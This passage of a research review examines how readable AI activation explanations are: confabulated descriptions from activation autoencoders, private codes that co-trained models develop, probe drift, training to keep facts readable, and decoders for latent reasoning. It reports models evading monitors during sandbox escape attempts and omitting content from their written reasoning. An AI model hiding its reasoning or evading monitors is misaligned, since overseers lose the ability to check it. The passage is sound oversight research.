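
In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. They tested the descriptions by asking a separate language model questions whose answers differed between two very similar texts, such as who lent a book to whom. Over the first few hundred training steps, the descriptions became more helpful for answering these questions, but the share of claims that the text did not support rose.

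The same combination appeared in the four systems Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model could classify the source text correctly from the description 79% to 86% of the time, but the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the description's claims. Some of these claims may be true, because a correct claim about what the target model predicts will come next would count as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

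### How much depends on the warm start

Zhang and Turner changed the warm start to see how much of it survives later training. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B and first had Claude end every list of features with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, probably because the descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes doesn't help distinguish one activation from another.

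They then had Claude write lists that were related to the text but false.

| Warm start | FVE after training | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lists | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False lists | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. A developer can therefore tell almost nothing from the FVE about which system to believe. The FVE is no better for comparing models, since the Opus 4.6 system makes far more accurate claims than either but has an FVE of only 0.61.

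Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the success of the false descriptions. First, a little true content may be enough. Claude's false lists usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system that learned from only the last paragraph of each ordinary list reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude invents different things about cooking than about law, a reconstructor that has seen many examples can infer the topic from the invention, which would make the descriptions a private code. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes.

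### Rewarding more than the match

A direct remedy is to reward accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the text and likely continuations of it. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. For instance, the description of a notice about a Korean language programme began with an "academic event or presentation announcement" that "likely" took place at a university. When they added the reward only for the last 50 steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. This check covers only claims about the text, so the reward does not directly improve claims about what the model is thinking.

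Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstructor's task. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess, so a partly informative description can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If a description narrows this to left or right, the average of the two remaining directions is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. The description "left or right" then helps because it rules out up and down.

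| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as informative as before. Most of their claims were still unsupported by the text, which is unsurprising because the new objective does not reward such support either.

### Flipping one claim at a time

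In July 2026, Dingeto tested which claims the reconstruction depends on, using the system Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. For a description z, the reconstruction score is

r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − c) / (1 − c)

where cos measures how closely the directions of the two activations agree, and c is the agreement one would get with an unrelated activation. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. A language model then changed one specific claim at a time, for example by replacing a name with another name, and Dingeto calculated

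effect of the claim = r(original description) − r(description with the claim flipped)

The edits must not change anything else. The first language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. Its replacement made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The original descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but few of their specific claims affected it much. Of 1,517 such claims, 4.2% had an effect larger than 0.02, 2.1% larger than 0.05, and 1.6% larger than 0.10. If a description named the wrong person or date, a reader usually couldn't tell from the score.

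The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that correspond to something in the activation. In a control, Dingeto used topics that the activation was known to contain, and the reconstruction score identified them only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be 2.1/0.28, or about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control concerned topics and used a different procedure. Descriptions also tend to repeat the same claim. The one for the carrot couplet mentions the rabbit many times, so if a single mention were flipped, the reconstructor could still use the others.

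Dingeto then altered whole descriptions to see what the score depends on. Paraphrasing preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words preserved only 4%. The score therefore depends on a description's general meaning, whereas a private code would depend on exact wording. This supports Anthropic's advice to read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several positions.

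Many of the specific facts may be missing from the activation. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%. A linear probe can miss information, and the target model's later layers seem to contain some of these facts. When the description got a claim wrong, the logit lens ranked the true word among its top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the verbalizer reads and in 10.1% at the last layer Dingeto tested.

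Dingeto also trained the verbalizer to make claims that affect the reconstruction. The training score improved, but the audit found no more such claims than before. The verbalizer had rearranged its sentences in a way that changed what the score counted.

### Private codes in stories with known contents

With real text, it is hard to know exactly what an activation should contain. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on made-up stories that follow a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each drawn from a list of 8 to 20 words. The verbalizer reads an activation taken after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending, so the activation cannot contain those last two.

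The verbalizer and reconstructor first trained on correct descriptions of complete stories, then on the reconstruction score. In one story, Mia goes to a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description scored 0.94, but only the name was right.

| Part of the story | True word | Word in the description | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
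| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" mattered most, although the activation could not contain the activity, so the pair must have been using the word to convey something else. The warm start had trained the verbalizer to name an activity in every description. Because the verbalizer had no way to identify the right one, it could use the word as a code for other information. The hypothetical reporter in the eliciting latent knowledge contest could do the same with its answers to questions that people cannot settle.

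Dingeto ran the standard training five times, three with these stories and two with stories about a marketplace, and private codes appeared every time. In the parts of the story that carried a code, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of words that were true.

The verbalizer sometimes failed to report facts that could be decoded from the activations. In the marketplace stories, fresh probes recovered some facts from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the descriptions gave them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. The reconstruction score did not penalise the verbalizer for leaving these facts out, as long as its words helped the reconstructor in other ways.

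To test whether the false words were private symbols, Dingeto replaced the co-trained reconstructor with an independent one. For the parts of the story that carried a code, the co-trained reconstructor had depended on 53% to 89% of the words, while the independent one depended on only 8% to 23%. The independent one still responded to true words, so it was not simply a weaker reconstructor. The result was nearly the same with one trained on descriptions that were phrased differently and gave the facts in a different order, so the codes did not consist of a shared sentence pattern.

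No codes appeared when Dingeto first trained the target model to keep chosen facts readable.

### From small models to large ones

The experiment shows that private codes can develop from the reconstruction objective alone, without any reward for hiding information. It also shows that a warm start on true descriptions does not always prevent them. The codes used ordinary English words in grammatical sentences, so a person reading that Mia was at the market with a mirror would have no reason to suspect a code.

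The small experiment does not show that the autoencoders for Claude or other large models contain such codes. Its models had only eight layers and read stories with five variable words. With so few facts to convey and words to choose from, a pair of models can easily learn a code. In a large system, the reconstructor starts with much more knowledge of English, so ordinary descriptions may be the easiest code to learn. Dingeto's account of the experiment also mentions no KL penalty, which might have kept the words closer to their original use.

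Dingeto's test of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, falls between the two. At the most lenient threshold, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the content words in its descriptions, but only 6% of the words occurred in the text. This resembles the pattern in the stories. However, Dingeto measured it with the co-trained reconstructor, so the result does not show whether another reader could have used the false words.

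For larger models, the best evidence against a purely private code is that training also makes the descriptions more useful to independent readers. Lek and colleagues used a separate language model that had never trained with the verbalizer, and it answered detailed questions better as the reconstruction improved. At least part of the added information was therefore in the ordinary meaning of the words. The rest of the improvement could still come from conventions that only the verbalizer and reconstructor share. Language models did most of the reading in these tests, and none of the experiments measured whether people make better decisions with the descriptions than without them.

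Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen their systems develop steganography after a warm start, but they consider it likely "with enough optimization pressure". Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can at least make the descriptions less useful while reconstruction keeps improving. All their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but after that the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen3-8B solves maths problems and about the period of a book.

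They suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with other content that helps the reconstructor more, which could happen without a code. One variant, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. People can read such quotations but learn only what was already in the text. Neither group reports giving the later descriptions to a reconstructor from another training run, which would show how much of the further improvement depends on a private code.

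## Language models trained to keep chosen facts readable

The private codes that Dingeto found in the story experiments did not develop when the target model had first learned to keep some of each story's facts readable. The model learned this through RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), a form of target training.

### Heads on a hidden layer

Each of RECAP's linear heads predicts a designated fact from the activation at one layer. Written in terms of the target model's weights, the training loss is

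total loss = L_LM(θ) + w × L_heads(h(θ), y)

Here θ stands for those weights, h(θ) for the activation they produce, and y for the correct label. L_LM is the usual penalty for giving the next token a low probability. Because the activation depends on θ, training on the second term adjusts the layers that compute the activation as well as the heads.

In the stories, the external targets are the words that filled the template. In real text, they are facts that a program can work out from the preceding words.

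All of Dingeto's decodability results come from fresh probes rather than the heads, which may have adapted to the model and can reduce their loss without learning anything about the text.

### Pulling activations towards their reconstruction

RECAP needs labels, so it would be convenient to train the target model on a reconstruction score instead. A reader produces an estimate ĥ of the activation h, and the model's loss gains the term

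λ × ‖h − ĥ‖²

which rewards the model for activations that the reader can reconstruct.

Suppose an activation is two numbers, (3, 2), where the first encodes a story's place and the second its object. The reader recovers the first but always outputs the average for the second, which is 0. Its estimate is therefore (3, 0), and the squared distance from the activation is 4. The reader could reduce this distance by learning to recover the object, but the model can also reduce it to zero by always setting the second number to 0. The reader's estimate is then correct, but the activation no longer contains the object.

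Dingeto found this kind of loss, known as representation collapse, at every strength tested. Newly fitted probes also became less accurate, so the information had not just moved into a form the old probes could not decode. The model predicted text as well as before, so a developer who monitored only its performance would have missed the change.

An earlier experiment suggests why self-prediction has this effect. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict their own hidden activations as well as perform their main task. Both the prediction and its target depend on the network's weights, so a network can improve its score either by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict. The networks became simpler on two measures of complexity, and the effect was usually larger when self-prediction counted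 for more in training. Most stayed about as accurate on the main task, but the smallest ones failed to learn it properly when self-prediction counted the most. Premakumar and colleagues regard the simplification as a benefit, but they did not test which facts a probe could still recover.

An external label prevents this, because the correct answer remains "compass" whatever the model does to its activations.

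### Probes that go out of date

Another option is to leave the training objective alone, fit a probe once and keep using it. Dingeto found that the performance of such probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps of training the target model, an effect called probe drift. The information was still in the model, but training had changed how it was represented.

A probe can recover from drift without new labels. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and collected about 7,000 pairs of activations. From these pairs one can fit a map

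h_old ≈ A × h_new + c

where A is a matrix and c a constant list of numbers. Applying the map before the old probe restored its accuracy in all nine cases tested, including cases where the two models came from different training runs. A pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, so the model had also stretched or skewed the space of activations.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports drift in larger models. Duan fitted probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and personal data, then updated the models and retested the same probes. Duan measured their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

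Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The probes for personal data were the most fragile, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle such data differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a model to refuse requests affected probes much more than quantization did.

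Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in a sample of 42 cases, and these typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, a map fitted without labels recovered at least half of the loss in all 111 cases that needed repair, and the probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original AUC.

An overseer who knows that the model has changed can therefore manage drift. But a map only restores access to what the model stores, and ordinary training may not lead the model to store the fact the overseer needs. RECAP is meant to change what the model stores.

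### Stories with known contents

In the stories, fresh probes recovered the designated facts 100% of the time in all five RECAP runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of this loss when using natural logarithms). As expected, the heads recovered nothing about the activity and ending, because these come later in the story than the activation.

Dingeto then trained new verbalizers and reconstructors on these activations as before. An earlier verbalizer had described Mia's forest as a market and her compass as a mirror. For the same story, a new one reported that Mia was in the forest with a compass. Flipping the name, place or object each lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. The description also included an activity and an ending, one right and one wrong, but flipping either did not change the score.

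In a larger test on one pair of models, Dingeto compared the verbalizers' claims with the stories:

| Claims about | False claims, ordinary target model | False claims, RECAP target model |
|---|---|---|
| Name, place and object | 733 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Activity and ending | 698 of 800 | 706 of 800 |

Each activity and ending comes from a list of eight, so random guesses would be wrong in 700 of 800 cases (87.5%). With or without RECAP, the verbalizer guessed about things it had no information about, so a reader would need some other way to tell which parts of its output to ignore.

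No private codes appeared in any RECAP run, and an independent reconstructor could use the descriptions almost as well as the co-trained one. This was true even when Dingeto designated only one of the three facts. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the other parts of the description, and did not establish why they disappeared. The facts without heads also became harder to decode in this experiment, which used a single training run, so making one fact readable may have made the others less readable.

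### The cost on real text

Dingeto next trained Pythia-160M further on 500 million tokens of ordinary text, with prediction heads attached to its sixth layer. One kind of head predicted whether each word in a set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Another kind predicted which of these words appeared eight tokens back, when one of them did. Dingeto also trained a control model on the same text without these heads.

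The table shows results for the first kind of target. "Balanced" means the head loss gives more weight to words that are present, to make up for their rarity.

| Designated words | Head loss | w | Rise in language-modelling loss | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 nats | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 nats | 0.95–0.97 |
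| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

The control's AUC is well above 0.5, presumably because the topic of a text already makes some words more likely than others.

A rise of 0.010 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 1% lower than before. The estimate comes from three training runs and has a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true rise could be zero. For 512 words, the probability is 13% to 18% lower, which is a large drop for a language model. The activation has only 768 numbers, and keeping 512 facts readable may crowd out other content. However, the heads also had ten times as much weight in the 512-word run as in the 64-word run with the smaller rise, so the number of words may not explain the whole difference.

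With 512 words and the plain loss, training appeared to succeed, but fresh probes found that nothing had become decodable. The heads had learned to predict "absent" every time. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of passages. A head that always gives it a probability of 50% has a loss of

−ln(0.5) = 0.69

A head that always gives it 1% has a loss of

−0.01 × ln(0.01) − 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.056

The loss falls by 92% even though the head has learned nothing about any particular passage. If each occurrence of the word counts 100 times as much, always answering 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, compared with 1.4 for always answering 50%. The head can then get below 1.4 only by distinguishing passages that contain the word from those that don't. When Dingeto balanced the loss this way, the words became decodable.

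The design of the target also affected how much harm the training did. With 64 words and the plain loss, reducing w from 1.0 to 0.3 brought the AUC back almost to the control's level. The word eight tokens back remained decodable 95% of the time even at w = 0.03, with no measurable harm. That target has no option equivalent to "absent", because the head's output is always one of the 64 words.

### Decay without the heads

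Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. To test whether the 64-word model would stay decodable, Dingeto removed the heads and trained it for another 2,000 steps on web text, fitting new probes along the way.

| Further training | AUC for word present | Accuracy for word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 steps without heads | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
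| 2,000 steps without heads | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| 2,000 steps, heads used every tenth step | 0.85–0.90 | 89% |
| Control after 2,000 steps | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Every probe was new, so probe drift does not explain the loss. The facts became harder to read just as quickly when Dingeto used more of the original kind of text, so the new text was not the cause either. A developer would therefore have to keep the heads in place through every later stage of training. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit, but Dingeto did not measure how this affected the model's predictions. Each of these results comes from a single run.

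### From the activation to a description

Decodable facts help a person reading a description of the activation only if the description includes them. Dingeto trained verbalizers and reconstructors on activations from both versions of Pythia-160M. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words in the descriptions had occurred in the last 64 tokens, depending on the training run. For the control, the figure was between 0% and 6%. The RECAP descriptions also mentioned 29% of the designated words that were present, compared with 7% for the control.

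At the most lenient threshold, the reconstruction depended on 78% of the words in the RECAP descriptions, but only 44% of the words were true. The control had a wider gap, at 48% and 6%. Even so, the codes may have persisted in the descriptions, although they disappeared in the stories.

The verbalizer seems to be the weak point. When Dingeto set a fresh probe to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for various verbalizers. A larger verbalizer did no better, and neither did one rewarded directly for true statements during training.

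Dingeto therefore suggests using the verbalizer to propose claims and a probe to check them. The probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96 on the RECAP model and 0.82 on the control. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with whichever false words gave the best reconstruction score. These substitutions barely lowered that score. The probe still detected the false words on the RECAP model, with an AUC of 0.95, because editing the description does not change the activation. On the control, the AUC fell to 0.51, close to chance.

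This protection covers only the designated words. The probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the control for the next 64 most frequent words, which had no heads, even when the false words were chosen at random.

### Information that is stored but not used

RECAP does not ensure that the model uses the facts it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the trained layer with another one, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The rapid decay without the heads fits this result, since ordinary training put little pressure on the model to preserve facts that did not help it predict text.

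Models not trained for readability show a similar gap. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Probes could read the answers to simple tasks almost perfectly from the earliest point. But pushing the activation in the direction the probe used had no detectable effect on the model's answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The edit changed only one layer, so the information may have affected the answer by another route.

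*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. The study used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features, then removed 16 at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the answer to 13% of true-or-false questions. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. An accurate probe can therefore rely partly on information that has little effect on the answer.

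Training for decodability can also change behaviour. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied robot-control models that often ignored instructions and reached for whichever object they had usually handled in training. The researchers added linear heads that had to mark which parts of the camera image belonged to the object named in the instruction. The training data for the heads paired recorded scenes with new instructions, but did not show the robot carrying them out. One model's success rate on a simulated test rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, even though the researchers removed the heads before testing it.

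They argue that the model already had a weak signal for the named object, but its tendency to reach for the familiar one overrode it. The heads strengthened this signal without much changing its direction. To support this, they amplified the signal in a model trained without the heads, and its success rate on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%.

This result probably differs from Dingeto's because of which fact was chosen. A robot needs information about which object to pick up, and later layers already responded to that signal. A language model has much less use for a record of whether a certain word occurred in the last 64 tokens, and it can look back at the earlier text anyway. This complicates the use of RECAP for oversight, because making it easier to read whether a model has recognised a safety test might also make the model more likely to act on that recognition.

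### Where the human meaning came from

A person understands a head's output "compass" because the labels use that word for compasses, and nothing else in the training favours the correct meaning. If the labelling program had swapped "compass" and "mirror", the heads would have learned the swapped labels equally well. Fresh probes fitted to the same labels would also have scored 100%, and a person would have misread every story that contained either object.

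The verbalizer's vocabulary came from people too, through its warm start, but that had not prevented codes from developing with ordinary target models. In those models, the place and object had become hard to decode by the time the verbalizer read the activation. RECAP made the true words available, and true words identify an activation well, so a private convention may have been less useful to the pair. This doesn't fully explain the runs in which Dingeto designated only one fact.

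Because the labels matter so much, the method is hard to apply to the facts overseers most want to know. For the hypothetical diamond, nobody has correct labels for the cases where people are fooled. Developers know which situations are safety tests because they build them, but such a label describes the situation, not what the model has concluded about it. Training on it could teach a model to recognise tests it would otherwise have missed, so that the heads create the state they were supposed to reveal.

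The evidence also comes from small models. The largest model Dingeto used RECAP on was Pythia-160M, and many of the results come from a single training run. All the readers were probes or language models, so no one has tested whether people make better decisions with the information.

### The contrast with penalising a detector

RECAP gives a model an incentive to keep chosen facts readable by a probe. Penalising a model for what a probe detects creates the opposite incentive, and can remove the signal without changing the behaviour. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that such penalties can also improve the behaviour while leaving the signal readable.

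RECAP's failures are also easier to notice, because the developer has external labels and knows what a fresh probe should find. This is how Dingeto discovered that the heads for 512 words had learned nothing. However, the heads reward the model only for storing the fact where they can read it. A model could keep an accurate copy there but compute with the fact elsewhere, and a fresh probe on the same layer would still score perfectly.

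## Hidden reasoning steps trained to be translated into text

In Dingeto's experiments, the language model stored the chosen facts but hardly used them. A model that solves a problem in steps needs its intermediate results, so these may be better to make readable. Several research groups have tried this with latent reasoning, in which a model works through the steps as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. They train a decoder to turn the vectors into text that matches solutions prepared in advance. However, the decoder's score doesn't measure whether the model reached its answer that way.

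### From written steps to vectors

A language model that reasons in words writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. In latent reasoning, the model skips the word and takes its own activation as the next input:

hₖ = last-layer activation after the question and h₁, …, hₖ₋₁

In latent reasoning, a model uses a few vectors in place of written steps, then writes its answer in words. Coconut, an early method by Hao and colleagues, teaches this by gradually replacing written steps with vectors. CODI, by Shen and colleagues, trains one model to reason both in text and in vectors, and to have matching activations at the answer in both cases. Latent reasoning saves time, but it removes the text an overseer would otherwise read.

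The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before their release, is already concerned about losing this text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have another language model review a system's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

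One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

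Monitoring actions alone is a poor substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards.

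A model's layers can carry out several reasoning steps before it writes a word, even without feeding vectors back into the model. Latent reasoning, which does feed vectors back, is simpler to study because its hidden steps occupy known positions where a decoder can be attached.

### A model that decodes its own vectors

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a single model both to reason in vectors and to translate them. They call the method Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR). It minimises

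total loss = answer loss + decoding loss

The answer loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, given the question and the vectors. The decoding loss is high when the model gives the prepared solution a low probability, given only the vectors. Both losses change the weights that produce the vectors, so this is target training. The model does not see the question while decoding, so it cannot write a plausible solution by solving the problem again.

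One of their examples shows how this works. Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question asks how long the return takes. The text-only version of SELR proceeds as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces six vectors, each of which becomes the input for the next.
2. It reads the question and the vectors and writes an answer.
3. In a separate run, it receives only the vectors and an instruction to decode them, and writes the steps.

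The decoded steps were 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5. They are correct, but the model's own answer was 2. The vectors must have conveyed the speeds and times, because the decoding run had no other source for them. They may not have contained the results 3, 30 and 5, since the decoder could have done the arithmetic itself.

SELR's accuracy depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on school maths, first pairing each vector with one equation and then decoding the whole solution from all six vectors. SELR solved 42.5% of the test problems, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for a version that wrote out its reasoning in over 150 tokens. The written-reasoning version solved only 10.3% when they cut its reasoning off after six tokens, but this comparison favours SELR because that version had never learned to reason so briefly.

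SELR did better on questions about images. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 63.7% across six benchmarks after SELR training, compared with 61.3% after training on written reasoning and 62.9% before either. On one benchmark, it took 0.81 seconds per problem with SELR, 7.05 seconds with written reasoning, and 1.64 seconds before training. Without the decoding loss, SELR's average fell to 61.5%, so making the vectors decodable did not reduce accuracy here. The prepared solutions also show the model how to solve the problems, which may explain the gain.

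Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how similar the translations were to the prepared solutions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "somewhat related but with notable discrepancies" and 4 means closely related with small differences. In the version of SELR that decodes one vector at a time, summaries of the question scored 4.3, descriptions of the image 3.3 and the reasoning itself 3.4. The reasoning, which an overseer would most want to read, was much harder to recover than the question. An earlier system called Heima, which uses separate and larger decoders, scored 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2 on the same three parts. The two systems differ in too many ways to show how much SELR gained from letting the decoding loss reach the vectors.

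### A separate decoder for each step

SIM-CoT (Wei et al., 2025) also lets the decoder shape the vectors, but uses a second network as the decoder. During training, that network must produce one written step from each vector. This prevents the vectors from becoming nearly identical, a common failure in latent reasoning.

*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a model that answers questions about images. The model produces three vectors, and a small decoder turns each one into the next part of the prepared solution, so the decoded text is partly a forecast of the next step. One further loss trains the decoder to produce activations that resemble the vectors when it is given the written steps. Another trains the model so that each vector predicts the one after it. Developers discard the decoder after training but can keep a copy for inspection.

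CoLT averaged 79.1% over eight benchmarks. SIM-CoT averaged 74.0% on the same base model, which averaged 75.7% with written reasoning and 69.5% when it answered directly. CoLT was about ten times faster than written reasoning. On four of the benchmarks, adding only the loss for decoding the next step raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 68.0%.

The loss that compares the decoder's activations with the vectors raised accuracy to 69.3% by itself, which is hard to explain because, in the published formula, this loss can change only the decoder, and the decoder plays no part in answering. The code may differ from the formula. Accuracy also does not measure whether the vectors became readable, and Hu and colleagues' only evidence that they did is two decoded examples.

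### Reasoning in a vocabulary of codes

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replace the vectors with codes from a fixed list of 10,000. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), has three main stages:

1. An encoder compresses pictures of written solutions into short sequences of codes, and a decoder learns to recover the text. The decoder's errors also change the encoder and the codes.
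2. A language model learns to write a solution's codes and then the answer. The decoder continues to train on the codes, but the researchers block its error signal from reaching the language model.
3. The language model learns by reinforcement. It earns most of its reward for correct answers, and a smaller reward if a frozen second model also answers correctly after reading the question and the decoded text.

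The decoder is therefore isolated from the language model only in the second stage. In the first stage it helps determine what the codes mean, and in the third the model gets a higher reward when the decoded text leads to the right answer. This reward resembles the proposal to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. Here the other AI is frozen, so it cannot learn a private code. But it also sees the question and may solve the problem without the text, and then the reward doesn't depend on the translation.

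A 4-billion-parameter base model trained with DLR solved 63.3% of school maths problems using 6.5 codes on average. The same base model trained on written reasoning solved 81.2% using 127 tokens. On competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% with about 30 codes and 69.4% with about 311 tokens of written reasoning. Leaving out the reward for useful text lowered the school maths score from 63.3% to 59.6%, but the researchers do not report whether it also made the translations worse.

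The table compares the methods. Each row uses different benchmarks or a different base model, except that SIM-CoT and CoLT share both.

| Method | Does the decoder shape the vectors or codes? | Accuracy | Accuracy with written reasoning | Evidence about the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELR, school maths | Yes | 42.5% | 64.1% | Example of correct steps with a wrong answer |
| SELR, images | Yes | 63.7% | 61.3% | Reasoning rated 3.4 out of 5 |
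| SIM-CoT, images | Yes | 74.0% | 75.7% | Not reported for this test |
| CoLT, images | Yes | 79.1% | 75.7% | Two examples |
| DLR, school maths | Yes, except in the second stage | 63.3% | 81.2% | Examples only |

### What the translation can leave out or add

A vector can hold far more information than its translation. Each activation in Llama-3.2-1B contains 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits per number SELR's six vectors can hold about 197,000 bits. The three equations about Tom's ship have 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. The decoding loss rewards the model for encoding the equations but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. The rest of the network could use this extra information without changing the text, as it could with the scores in a concept layer.

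Codes narrow this channel considerably. Each code is one of 10,000 and carries at most about 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits. That is still enough for a short hidden message, and the model can also bypass the codes by looking back at the question when it answers.

The decoder can add content too. In one example from Chang, Liu and colleagues, the question is about Eliza's wages, but the decoded text is about someone called Ethan. In another, the decoded text changes a runner's metres to miles. They regard these errors as trivial because the calculations are right. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain similar false details.

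In a third, more serious example, Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It will grow 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and watering it costs $3 a year. The question asks how many years pass before he starts to earn money. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.50 to get 135, then multiplies that by 12. The model still gave the correct answer, 1. Chang, Liu and colleagues attribute the strange numbers to noise in the decoding and take the correct answer as a sign that the codes were sound. But the model may have found the answer directly from the question or guessed a small number.

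The ship example has the opposite fault, since the decoded steps were right but the answer was wrong. This is likely to happen because the decoder learns from correct solutions, and nothing in the training rewards it for reporting the model's mistakes. An overseer reading the steps would learn how to reach the correct answer, 5, but not why the model answered 2.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test for it by having GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agrees with the model's answer. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.26 when it was wrong. They take the difference as a sign that the text reflects real reasoning, but it could arise even if the text were unrelated to the model's reasoning. Suppose the decoded text leads to the correct answer 60% of the time, whatever the model answers. It would agree with 60% of the model's right answers,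 but with a wrong answer only if it happened to contain the same mistake. The low score for wrong answers is more informative, because it shows that the text usually fails to explain the model's errors.

### Removing and replacing the vectors

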